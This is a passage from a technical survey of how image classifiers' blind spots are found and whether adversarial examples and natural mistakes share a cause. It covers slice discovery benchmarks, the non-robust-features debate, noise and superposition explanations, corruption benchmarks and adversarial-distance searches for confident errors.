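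Here $z$ is the embedding, $y$ the true label and $\hat{y}$ the predicted one. If $\gamma$ is 0, the model groups pictures only by what they show. A larger $\gamma$ makes it separate mistakes from correct predictions, but the pictures in each group may then have less in common.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems they had created, each with a known slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The slices were rare in the training data, lacked a feature that usually went with the label, or had many wrong training labels. Domino found the slice in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and the first name it suggested for the slice was exactly right in 35%.

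Some parts of Domino helped only in certain settings. For classifiers trained normally on photographs, CLIP's embeddings did no better than those from a network trained on images alone. When the slice came from a misleading correlation, sorting the examples by true and predicted label worked better than the mixture model. Domino also missed nearly two thirds of the slices, so an auditor who finds nothing with it has little evidence that the classifier has no blind spots, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a result can create a false sense of security.

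### Planted blind spots

Researchers can't count the blind spots that a discovery method misses unless they know all the blind spots a classifier has. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, solved this by creating the blind spots themselves. They generated simple pictures of squares, circles and other shapes, and trained networks to detect whether a picture contained a square. To create a blind spot, they gave the wrong label to every training picture with a certain combination of features. They then checked that the network misclassified nearly all such pictures and classified nearly all the others correctly.

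They also planted blind spots in networks trained on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. One such blind spot was "elephants with people". The discovery rate is the share of planted blind spots that a method found:

| Method | Generated shapes | COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 |

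PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' own method, compresses the network's internal description of each picture to two numbers, adds the network's confidence, and looks for clusters. Barlow describes pictures with a network trained to resist adversarial examples. Barlow came last in both tests, but the robust network may not be the reason, because Barlow also groups pictures differently from the other methods.

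The drop from shapes to photographs is larger than it appears in the table, because the test with photographs was more lenient. A blind spot counted as found if a method covered at least 80% of it in the shapes, but only 50% in the photographs. All the methods did worse when a network had several blind spots, and a common failure was to merge two into one. Earlier tests had mostly used networks with a single planted blind spot, which made the methods look better than they are.

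A network trained on deliberately mislabelled pictures may fail differently from one with ordinary gaps in its training data. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted blind spots are good substitutes for natural ones.

### Can people use the results?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested slice discovery without planting blind spots. They trained a network to detect objects in COCO photographs and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on its results. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices of 20 pictures and described where they thought the network did badly. For comparison, some of the "slices" were random selections of misclassified pictures.

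The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on those photographs than on photographs of the object in general. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions | Pictures (of 20) that fitted the description |
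|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Significantly more pictures fitted the description with both methods than with the random mistakes, but only Domino led to significantly more correct descriptions. Domino did better even though PlaneSpot had found more of the planted blind spots and some of PlaneSpot's designers ran this study. A high score on planted blind spots may therefore be a poor guide to how much a method helps people.

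The study also found that descriptions were no more likely to be correct when the pictures clearly belonged together, contrary to the common assumption in the field that such a slice must reveal a real weakness. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted a description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot.

How these methods select pictures can explain this. Suppose a network correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that looks for groups with many mistakes may return only the other 10%. The user then sees only mistakes and concludes that the network can't handle zebras with people, although it classifies most of them correctly.

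People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each slice, and for slices from the two methods, all three descriptions matched only a quarter of the time and all three differed 30% of the time. An auditor should therefore treat a description as a guess and test it on new pictures before paying for a fix.

### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods build that test into the search. *GH-ESD* (2025) generates hypotheses about visible patterns and tests statistically whether each pattern affects the model's performance. It works on models that locate or outline individual objects, which can succeed on one object and fail on another in the same picture. It comes with a new benchmark because most existing ones cover only whole-picture labels and simple misleading correlations.

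Other methods use more information than the image and its label. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) adds the reports and patient data that accompany medical images. It looks for attributes, such as scan angle, that are associated with a much higher error rate among images of the same class. LADDER, as *CASPER* (2026) describes it, compares the average embedding of a class's correctly classified images with that of its misclassified images, then retrieves sentences that match the difference. LADDER needs no human labels for the attributes. *CASPER* is about choosing which slices to retest after a change to a system based on a language model.

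*CB-SLICE* (2026) finds groups of mistakes in concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand and then use them to predict the label. A bird classifier of this kind might predict wing colour and beak shape before naming the species. The method finds the concepts that contribute most to the mistakes, groups the misclassified pictures by their scores on those concepts, and names the concepts most responsible for each group. Because the explanation comes from the model's own calculation, nobody has to guess what the pictures have in common. The method needs the concept scores, which a customer who receives only labels and confidences doesn't have.

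These methods perform different tasks and need different access, so a single ranking would mean little. An auditor who finishes a search with any of them still doesn't know how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses that question. It uses "unknown unknowns" for failures that testers have not yet seen, however confident the system is, and "missing mass" for their total probability. If testers have seen 30 kinds of failure, the missing mass is the chance that the next session will produce a 31st. Testers continue until a statistical upper bound on this probability is low enough.

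One experiment needed 3,045 sessions with perfect labels. Having a language model label the sessions reduces the work for human reviewers, but the test then has to allow for the model's mistakes. The experiment needed 6,291 sessions with one method of doing this and 8,943 with another, which lets testers fix the share of sessions that people check. Every real failure must also have some chance of being checked by a person, however confident the model is. If people checked only the sessions the model flagged, they would never find a kind of failure it always missed, no matter how many sessions the testers ran.

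## 2018 to 2026: whether adversarial examples and ordinary mistakes have a common cause

Adversarial examples are easier to make than natural mistakes are to find. If both came from the same fault in the classifier, developers could perhaps use adversarial examples to reduce natural mistakes. This would work only if training against small changes to the input also repaired the fault, which a common cause doesn't guarantee.

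Earlier explanations, such as improbable pockets, linear behaviour and tilted boundaries, treated adversarial examples as a flaw separate from what lets a classifier label ordinary pictures correctly. In 2019 a group at MIT argued that the two are connected.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after the attacker's worst change within the budget:

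$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose a faint pattern is 0.01 brighter than average in pictures of cats and 0.01 darker than average in pictures of dogs. People can't see it, but it is enough to classify every picture correctly. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.02 can turn the cat version into the dog version, so the pattern is a useful feature but not a robust one. Training only for accuracy does not penalize a network for using it.

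To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues tried to train a network on nothing else:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Give each training picture a new label, chosen either at random or by a fixed rule that turns every deer into a "dog", every dog into a "frog" and so on.
3. Alter the picture slightly, with an L2 budget of 0.5, until the network gives it the new label.
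4. Train a second network from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels.
5. Test the second network on ordinary pictures with their true labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. If the alterations exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network would learn nothing from them about real dogs.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet pictures |
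|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because what a person sees in those training pictures doesn't match the labels. A network that learned from the visible animals would label deer in the test set as dogs and score close to zero. The trained network must instead have learned the faint patterns that made the first network classify pictures as dogs, and these patterns also occur in ordinary photographs of dogs.

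This gives a simple explanation of transfer. Networks trained on similar data learn similar faint patterns, so a change that exploits a pattern in one network will often work on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set, and the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that set.

They also tried to build a training set without the faint patterns. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same values for both. A network trained normally on the altered pictures was somewhat robust, which suggested that the vulnerability comes partly from the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this with a max-norm budget of 8/255. Their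 network kept 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, and they found that the rebuilt pictures still contained non-robust features. The evidence for a robust dataset is therefore much weaker than the evidence that faint patterns are useful.

### Leaks and bugs

The online journal Distill published six comments on the work in August 2019. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that no attempt to replicate the experiments failed. Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first. Each independently reproduced the relabelling experiment, then questioned what it shows.

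Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that an attack can add a little of a visible, robust feature too. Take a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a budget that allows changes of 0.1. Random labels have no connection with it, but the attack then moves it by 0.1 towards whichever label the picture received, and a network can learn from this slight agreement. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten robust features alone, and it scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures after training on the random-label set. (He compares this with 88%, which is the figure for Restricted ImageNet; the one for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%.)

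The fixed rule prevents such leaks. A deer labelled "dog" still looks like a deer after a change of 0.1, so the visible features still point to the wrong label. Goh's classifier scored 6.81% on the fixed-rule version, below the 10% expected from guessing, and he accepted that non-robust features probably explain most of the result.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns. His attack pushes a picture towards the wrong label on one network while keeping ten other networks, trained the same way from different random starts, on the right label. The figures are for CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 8/255:

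| Attack | Fools the network it targets | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures after training on the relabelled results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to use the features people see in them. It gave 75.9% of the test pictures the shifted label, calling a deer a dog, for example.

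Nakkiran also constructed a problem that has no faint patterns to learn. Each picture is all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier would withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. He trained a ResNet on 10,000 of these pictures until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its classification of almost every test picture. The network would have been robust if he had stopped after one pass through the data. Overfitting can therefore cause adversarial examples even when the data contains no faint patterns, much as Tanay and Griffin had argued.

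In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the MIT group replied that they had never meant to rule out that some adversarial examples are bugs. They claimed only that some exploit useful features, so fixing every bug would not remove all adversarial examples. The evidence supports this claim, which is weaker than the one in the title of their original paper.

Crawford and colleagues measured how often attacks exploit features and how often they exploit bugs. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and compared the copies' outputs for the original and altered pictures. If those outputs hardly changed, they called the altered picture an "adversarial bug", a blind spot of one particular set of weights. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of successful attacks that were allowed only very small changes produced bugs, while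 attacks allowed larger changes mostly exploited features. Bugs were also easier to undo. The small random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training restored the original label for about 86% of the pictures made to fool only one network, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples.

These two kinds of adversarial example could relate differently to natural mistakes. Some natural mistakes come from the training data. For example, any network trained on black dogs and white cats is likely to mislabel a white dog. Brittle features are closer to this kind of mistake because they also come from the training data, whereas a bug is specific to one training run.

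Two other Distill comments support this connection. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued that relying on non-robust features is a special case of relying on superficial correlations, which also makes classifiers fail under distribution shift. Eric Wallace showed that a network can learn to classify ordinary test pictures by training on another network's ordinary mistakes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explain this with a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs. It labels a horse on grass "frog", and a second network trained on that mistake learns to associate green with frogs, which is often correct. The horse is an ordinary mistake, but like the relabelled deer, it shows a classifier using a pattern that does predict the label.

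### Errors in noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues looked for the common cause in a classifier's mistakes on noisy pictures. Szegedy and colleagues had found that random noise causes few errors, but even a few mean that some misclassified picture lies very close to the original.

Take a CIFAR-10 picture, which contains 3,072 numbers, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each. Suppose that the classifier's boundary is flat and that it gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across it, and this part follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. One draw in 100 from a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations out on a given side, so the boundary must be 0.233 away. In general, with noise $\sigma$ and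 error rate $\mu$, the distance to the nearest error is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The noise in the other 3,071 directions doesn't affect the label, but it makes the total change much longer. A typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54 from the original, so a 1% error rate among such copies implies an error at 0.23, about 24 times closer. If the picture had only three numbers, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, and the nearest error would be farther away.

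The same formula implies that nearby errors are hard to remove. For the nearest error to be 0.5 away, the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, the classifier could misclassify only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million. Randomised smoothing uses the same geometry in reverse, deriving a guaranteed distance from a low error rate in noise.

Real boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues tested the prediction for a flat boundary. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for most pictures, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noise. The prediction was least accurate for an adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted.

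One of their examples uses the photograph of a panda. With noise of 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as miniature poodles. By the formula, the nearest image labelled "poodle" should be 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. When the attack was allowed to produce any wrong label, it found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away. Assuming a flat boundary gave a good estimate of the distance to one kind of error, but another kind was much closer.

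There is also a proof that if a classifier of any kind gets a share $\mu$ of a picture's noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary achieves this limit, and no other shape does better. The theorem doesn't cover the clean picture, where the evidence comes from the measurements. Those include one exception, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which withstood small changes without doing any better in noise.

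*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had proved a similar theorem about errors on unaltered inputs, for an artificial problem in which all the inputs lie on a sphere. For any model in that problem, the error rate on the test set limits the average distance to the nearest error. Such proofs need an exact description of the inputs, which nobody has for photographs. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) points to a different result. In some problems, adversarial examples exist solely because of how the classes are arranged, so even a classifier that makes no ordinary errors has them.

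Ford and colleagues make a strong case that errors on noisy pictures and adversarial examples result from the same boundary. But noise is also an alteration, and the noisy pictures that the network gets wrong are close to a picture that it labels correctly. A photo of a white dog isn't a noisy version of any training picture, so their formula gives no reason to expect that the same boundary causes the network to mislabel it.

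### Features that share directions

Another explanation comes from research on what happens inside networks. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but a network may need to represent many more features than that. It can fit them in by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. The cost is interference. If $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly a picture activates it, the network reads

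$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i),$$

where the sum comes from all the other active features whose directions overlap with that of $j$.

Suppose the direction for "wheel" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. An ordinary photograph might activate two of those at full strength, which adds 0.2 to the reading for "wheel". An attacker who activates all 50 at a fifth of full strength adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real wheel would.

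Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units and then reconstruct them. When features were rarely active, the networks packed more of them into the same space and generally became easier to fool. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit. The ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as the robust ones.

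Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis had to measure superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's values from a few learned features at a time. On ImageNet, the autoencoders rebuilt the layers of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks more accurately than those of an ordinary one, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. PGD examples also activated 351 features on average in the last stage, compared with 126 for ordinary pictures. But a single-step attack activated only 128, so an attack can fool a network without activating many extra features.

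They acknowledge that they could not change the amount of superposition in ResNet-18 to see whether its robustness changed too. Their result also fits Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which adversarial training makes a network drop its brittle features. That would also leave fewer features for the autoencoder to reconstruct, but the reduced superposition would be a by-product rather than the cause of the robustness.

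Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the overlap by forcing all the information through a narrow layer. In an artificial task, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps, and the changes PGD found pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer was wide enough for every class to have its own direction, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. Whether attacks transferred between networks also depended on the overlaps. When the training data had no correlations, each network arranged its features differently and 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when strong correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

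The effect was much weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a newer type of network, on CIFAR-10 and compared how an attack affected the uninvolved classes with what the overlaps predicted:

| Width of the last layer before the ten class scores | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Correlation between prediction and attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
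| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

The prediction works best in networks with a narrow layer, which few people would use in practice. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the correlation was 0.16, so the overlaps account for under 3% of the variation. Strong weight decay, which makes a network use fewer of its dimensions, brought the correlation back to 0.79 without a narrow layer. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but they do not claim that it is necessary.

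Other results are harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. If it were, adversarial training should always reduce superposition, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that this happens only when the task is demanding for the size of the network. On easier tasks, adversarial training can increase the number of features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also warn about sparse autoencoders, the tool used for measurement. On several standard evaluations, sparse autoencoders whose features had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

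Even if superposition turned out to be the main cause of adversarial examples, it would explain natural mistakes poorly. The theory assumes that ordinary pictures activate only a few features, which keeps interference low, and that an attacker succeeds by activating combinations of features that never occur in natural data. Natural mistakes, such as misclassifying a picture of a white dog, happen without these combinations.

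### Corrupted photographs

Developers can test whether adversarial training reduces natural mistakes without knowing what causes them. Ford and colleagues ran this test on pictures with added corruptions such as blur, fog and noise, using a benchmark with 15 types at five levels of severity. These pictures are not quite natural, but nobody computed the corruptions to fool a network, and many resemble the effects of real cameras and bad weather.

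On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both raised average accuracy. Adversarial training helped more with blur, and noise training helped more with noise. Both did badly on fog and low contrast. At the most severe level of contrast loss, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. This is possibly because fog and low contrast leave only small differences between pixels, which a network trained to withstand small changes has learned to ignore.

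They had no suitable adversarially trained network for ImageNet, so they tested only noise training there:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Even the large gain on noise depended on how the pictures were stored. It shrank from 27 percentage points to less than 4 when Ford and colleagues used copies saved as JPEG files, which look almost the same. On those copies, the noise-trained network scored 40.3% on Gaussian noise and the ordinary one scored 36.6%.

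The benchmark is still useful for checking defences, and it doesn't require an attack. Several defences that Athalye and colleagues had shown to rely on gradient masking did no better in noise than an undefended network. A defence that is said to be robust to small changes but doesn't help with noise is therefore suspect.

### Photographs that nobody altered

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, tested classifiers on unmodified photographs from the web. Their title uses "adversarial" for natural inputs selected because a classifier gets them wrong. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse, collected user-labelled photographs, and discarded any that a ResNet-50 classified correctly or whose correct label it gave a probability above 15%. To keep the mistakes varied, they limited each confusion, such as lynx for Persian cat, to 15 appearances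 in the shortlist. Then they picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs, shortlisted 1,452 and kept 80. The finished collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs.

Ordinary classifiers usually score above 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of these classes. DenseNet-121, which wasn't used to select the pictures in ImageNet-A, scored about 2% on them. This shows that networks with different designs share natural mistakes, just as they share adversarial examples. The score doesn't measure how often DenseNet-121 fails in use, because the researchers had removed the easy pictures.

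Adversarial training with a max-norm budget hardly helped. Changes to the network's design helped more, although accuracy remained low. These results are for the networks of 2019, but they are direct evidence against adversarial training as a common cure for adversarial examples and ordinary mistakes.

The mistakes suggest why. The classifiers labelled a dragonfly a skunk because of its black and white colours, and associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Many of these cues are robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 can't remove the snow from a photograph, so adversarial training does not penalise the network for relying on it. The white dog's coat colour is also useful on the training pictures and survives any small change, and a network that can no longer rely on faint textures may depend on colour even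 more.

A wider comparison by Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, covered 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Models that do better on the original test set usually do better on new photographs too, so they asked whether any technique raises accuracy on new photographs by more than this relationship predicts. Techniques that made models robust to artificial changes often produced little or no extra gain. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of pictures, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap in accuracy between the original test set and the new photographs.

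More data has also raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it is the best candidate for a single fix to both problems. But this is weak evidence that they have a common cause, because more data can correct two separate faults. New photographs can add white dogs to the training set, and can also make it easier for adversarial training to find a boundary that works on test pictures.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

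Lower accuracy on unaltered test pictures means more natural mistakes. With adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network made about 790 more mistakes on 10,000 such pictures. Larger networks and more training data have since narrowed the gap. The leading model on RobustBench is about one percentage point less accurate on unaltered pictures than the ordinary network in the same table. But it is much larger and was trained on far more pictures, so the comparison understates how much robustness reduces accuracy.

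Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts this loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. If the faint patterns that an attacker exploits also help a network to label ordinary pictures, a network that has to ignore them will make some mistakes it would otherwise have avoided. The loss isn't inevitable in every problem, however. Ilyas and colleagues describe one in which a classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds an accurate classifier that isn't robust, and only adversarial training finds the one that is both.

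Ford and colleagues' results tie nearby errors to a high error rate on noisy pictures. A network can improve on noisy pictures while getting worse on clean ones, so these results do not necessarily point the other way.

### Confidence in the mistakes that remain

A classifier that makes more mistakes could still have fewer unknown unknowns if it made most of them with low confidence. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared adversarially trained networks with ordinarily trained ones and found the robust networks considerably less overconfident, even on unaltered pictures. Overconfidence also depended on the network's design, including how it combines neighbouring values and which activation function it uses. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's early adversarially trained network was still confident in its remaining errors on altered digits.

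Adversarial training reduces the number of unknown unknowns only if lower confidence makes up for the additional mistakes. In 1,000 ordinary pictures, Mądry and colleagues' two networks would make about 48 mistakes with ordinary training and 127 with adversarial training. If the ordinary network's confidence exceeded the threshold on 80% of its mistakes, it would have about 38 unknown unknowns. The adversarially trained network would have fewer only if its confidence exceeded the same threshold on less than 30% of its mistakes.

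Lowering confidence is also less useful if it drops equally for correct and incorrect predictions. Fewer mistakes then exceed the threshold, but so do fewer correct predictions, and people have to check more of the classifier's work. Temperature scaling can already lower confidence in this way. To justify its loss of accuracy as a remedy for unknown unknowns, adversarial training would have to lower confidence mainly where the network is wrong. ImageNet-O, a second collection by Hendrycks and colleagues, is a severe test of whether confidence is lower on mistakes. It contains 2,000 photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence, so every label from those classes is wrong. DenseNet-121's confidence distinguished these photographs from ordinary ones little better than chance.

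## 2020 to 2026: using adversarial methods to find natural mistakes

Training networks to resist small image changes hardly improved their accuracy on the unaltered photographs in ImageNet-A. Attacks may still help an auditor, because they measure how easily a network's label for each picture changes, without requiring a person to label the picture first. The auditor can also choose what the attack may alter. An attack that rotates an object or adds a second one, instead of adjusting thousands of pixels, may produce a scene that a camera could record.

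### Pictures that flip after one step

In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) used an attack to study what a network had learned about each ImageNet class. They altered pictures with up to ten small gradient-sign steps and recorded when the label changed. They called a picture that kept its label through all ten steps a "prototype", since it must be typical of what the network associates with the class. A picture that lost its label after one step was a "criticism", a poor fit to what the network had learned.

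They then looked at a selection of both for the class "basketball":

| Basketball pictures | At least one black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | about 20% | 90% |

The network seemed to treat skin colour as evidence of basketball. To check this, Stock and Cisse collected pairs of photographs from the Internet that differed mainly in the skin colour of the people. The network labelled every picture of a black person "basketball" and gave the other picture in each pair a different label. Stock and Cisse didn't know why, but suggested that black people may appear more often in the basketball class than in the others. They also found that the network often labelled street lamps against a blue sky "traffic light". These are natural mistakes, since nobody altered the photographs, but a few chosen pairs can't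 show how common they are.

A test with people gave weaker support for using the attack to choose pictures. Workers saw six pictures from each of six classes, then assigned a new picture to one of the classes. They were right 57.1% of the time when the three prototypes and three criticisms per class were selected using the attack, 49.4% when they were selected using the network's confidence, and 49.8% when the pictures were random. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the differences could be due to chance.

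A classifier's label for some pictures is easy to change because two labels fit them. In another experiment, an attack changed the label for a picture of a jeep with a red cross on it to "ambulance". People accepted the new label for 22% of the altered pictures.

### Adversarial Distance

Stock and Cisse needed the network's weights and pictures with known labels. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Walter Bennette, Karsten Maurer and Sean Sisti designed a search for an auditor who has neither. They used the same setting as Bansal and Weld's search, and the oracle can check 50 pictures.

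Sending the oracle the pictures that flip most easily would not be enough. Predictions made with low confidence usually lie close to the boundary, so the search would mostly return mistakes that the confidence already warns about. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti therefore look for pictures that flip too easily for their confidence:

1. Take the pictures that received the label of interest with a confidence above 0.65.
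2. Alter each one until its label changes. The Boundary Attack, which they use, starts from a version so heavily altered that it already has a different label. It then takes random steps that bring the picture closer to the original while the label stays different. It needs only the classifier's labels.
3. Measure the average change per pixel.
4. Plot the changes against confidence and fit a smooth curve, which gives the change to expect at each confidence.
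5. Subtract the expected change from the actual one and send the pictures with the lowest results to the oracle.

In symbols, the *Adversarial Distance* of a picture $x$ is

$$\text{AdvDist}(x) = \text{MAE}\big(x,\, A(M,x)\big) - F(\hat{p}_x),$$

where $A(M,x)$ is the altered picture that changes the label given by the classifier $M$, MAE is the mean absolute difference between the two pictures' pixels, and $F(\hat{p}_x)$ is the value of the curve at the classifier's confidence $\hat{p}_x$.

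Suppose the classifier has labelled four pictures "cat", with these invented results:

| Picture | Confidence | Change needed | Change expected | Adversarial Distance | Order of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 3 |
| B | 0.97 | 1.6 | 3.0 | −1.4 | 1 |
| C | 0.97 | 3.3 | 3.0 | +0.3 | 4 |
| D | 0.85 | 1.4 | 1.9 | −0.5 | 2 |

Picture A needs the smallest change, but that is nearly normal for a confidence of 0.70. Picture B needs twice as large a change, yet it goes to the oracle first because most pictures at 0.97 need far more. (For the cats and dogs in their experiment, the researchers fitted the curve to the logarithm of the change. The order here would be the same.)

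The reasoning comes partly from Ilyas and colleagues' idea of non-robust features. A prediction based on a brittle feature should be easy to change, even if the classifier made it with high confidence. In one example, the classifier labelled a dog a cat, apparently because of a light-coloured hand in the picture. A small adversarial change corrected the label to "dog", and the dark nose then seemed to be the deciding feature. The researchers show only one such example from each dataset, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't test it.

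### What 50 labels found

The researchers trained a classifier on each of three collections and arranged for it to make confident mistakes:

| Pictures | Label searched | Source of the mistakes | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | Cat | No black cats in the training set | 81% |
| Faces | Male | Trained in colour, tested in shades of grey | 81% |
| Footwear | Not a shoe | 75 passes through the training data, when 25 were enough | 94% |

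They ran each search 1,000 times on each collection, using a different random pool of 2,000 pictures and 50 labels each time. The main measure was the Standardized Discovery Ratio, the number of mistakes found divided by the number expected from the classifier's confidence.

On cats and dogs, Adversarial Distance found about four times the expected number of mistakes after 20 labels, and still more than twice the expected number after 50. Random checking, checking the least confident predictions, and the searches by Lakkaraju and colleagues and by Bansal and Weld all found close to the expected number. On faces, the rival searches found nearly twice the expected number because the classifier was badly overconfident on grey pictures. Adversarial Distance had the highest ratio of found to expected mistakes on all three collections.

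The comparison with random checking is the most convincing because both searches picked predictions with similar confidence, but Adversarial Distance found more mistakes. How easily a picture's predicted label flips must therefore contain information about mistakes that the confidence does not.

Checking the least confident predictions still found more mistakes in total, as did Bansal and Weld's search. Either is a better choice for an auditor who only wants to find the most mistakes with 50 labels. Adversarial Distance is better suited to finding mistakes that the classifier's confidence gives no reason to expect.

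The search also found mistakes less often as it went on, because the most suspicious pictures were checked first. The researchers suggest using the mistakes found early to train a model that predicts further ones, as Maurer and Bennette's earlier search does.

The 1,000 runs make the averages precise, but they reuse the same three classifiers and draw overlapping pools from the same test pictures. The evidence that the searches find varied mistakes is also weak. The researchers measured how far each picture in the pool was from the nearest one the search had selected, and all the searches scored about the same. But their formula counts every selected picture, including those the classifier had labelled correctly, so a search could score well even if all the mistakes it found were of one kind. The first six mistakes found among the cat and dog pictures were all pictures of dogs with light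 fur or on light backgrounds.

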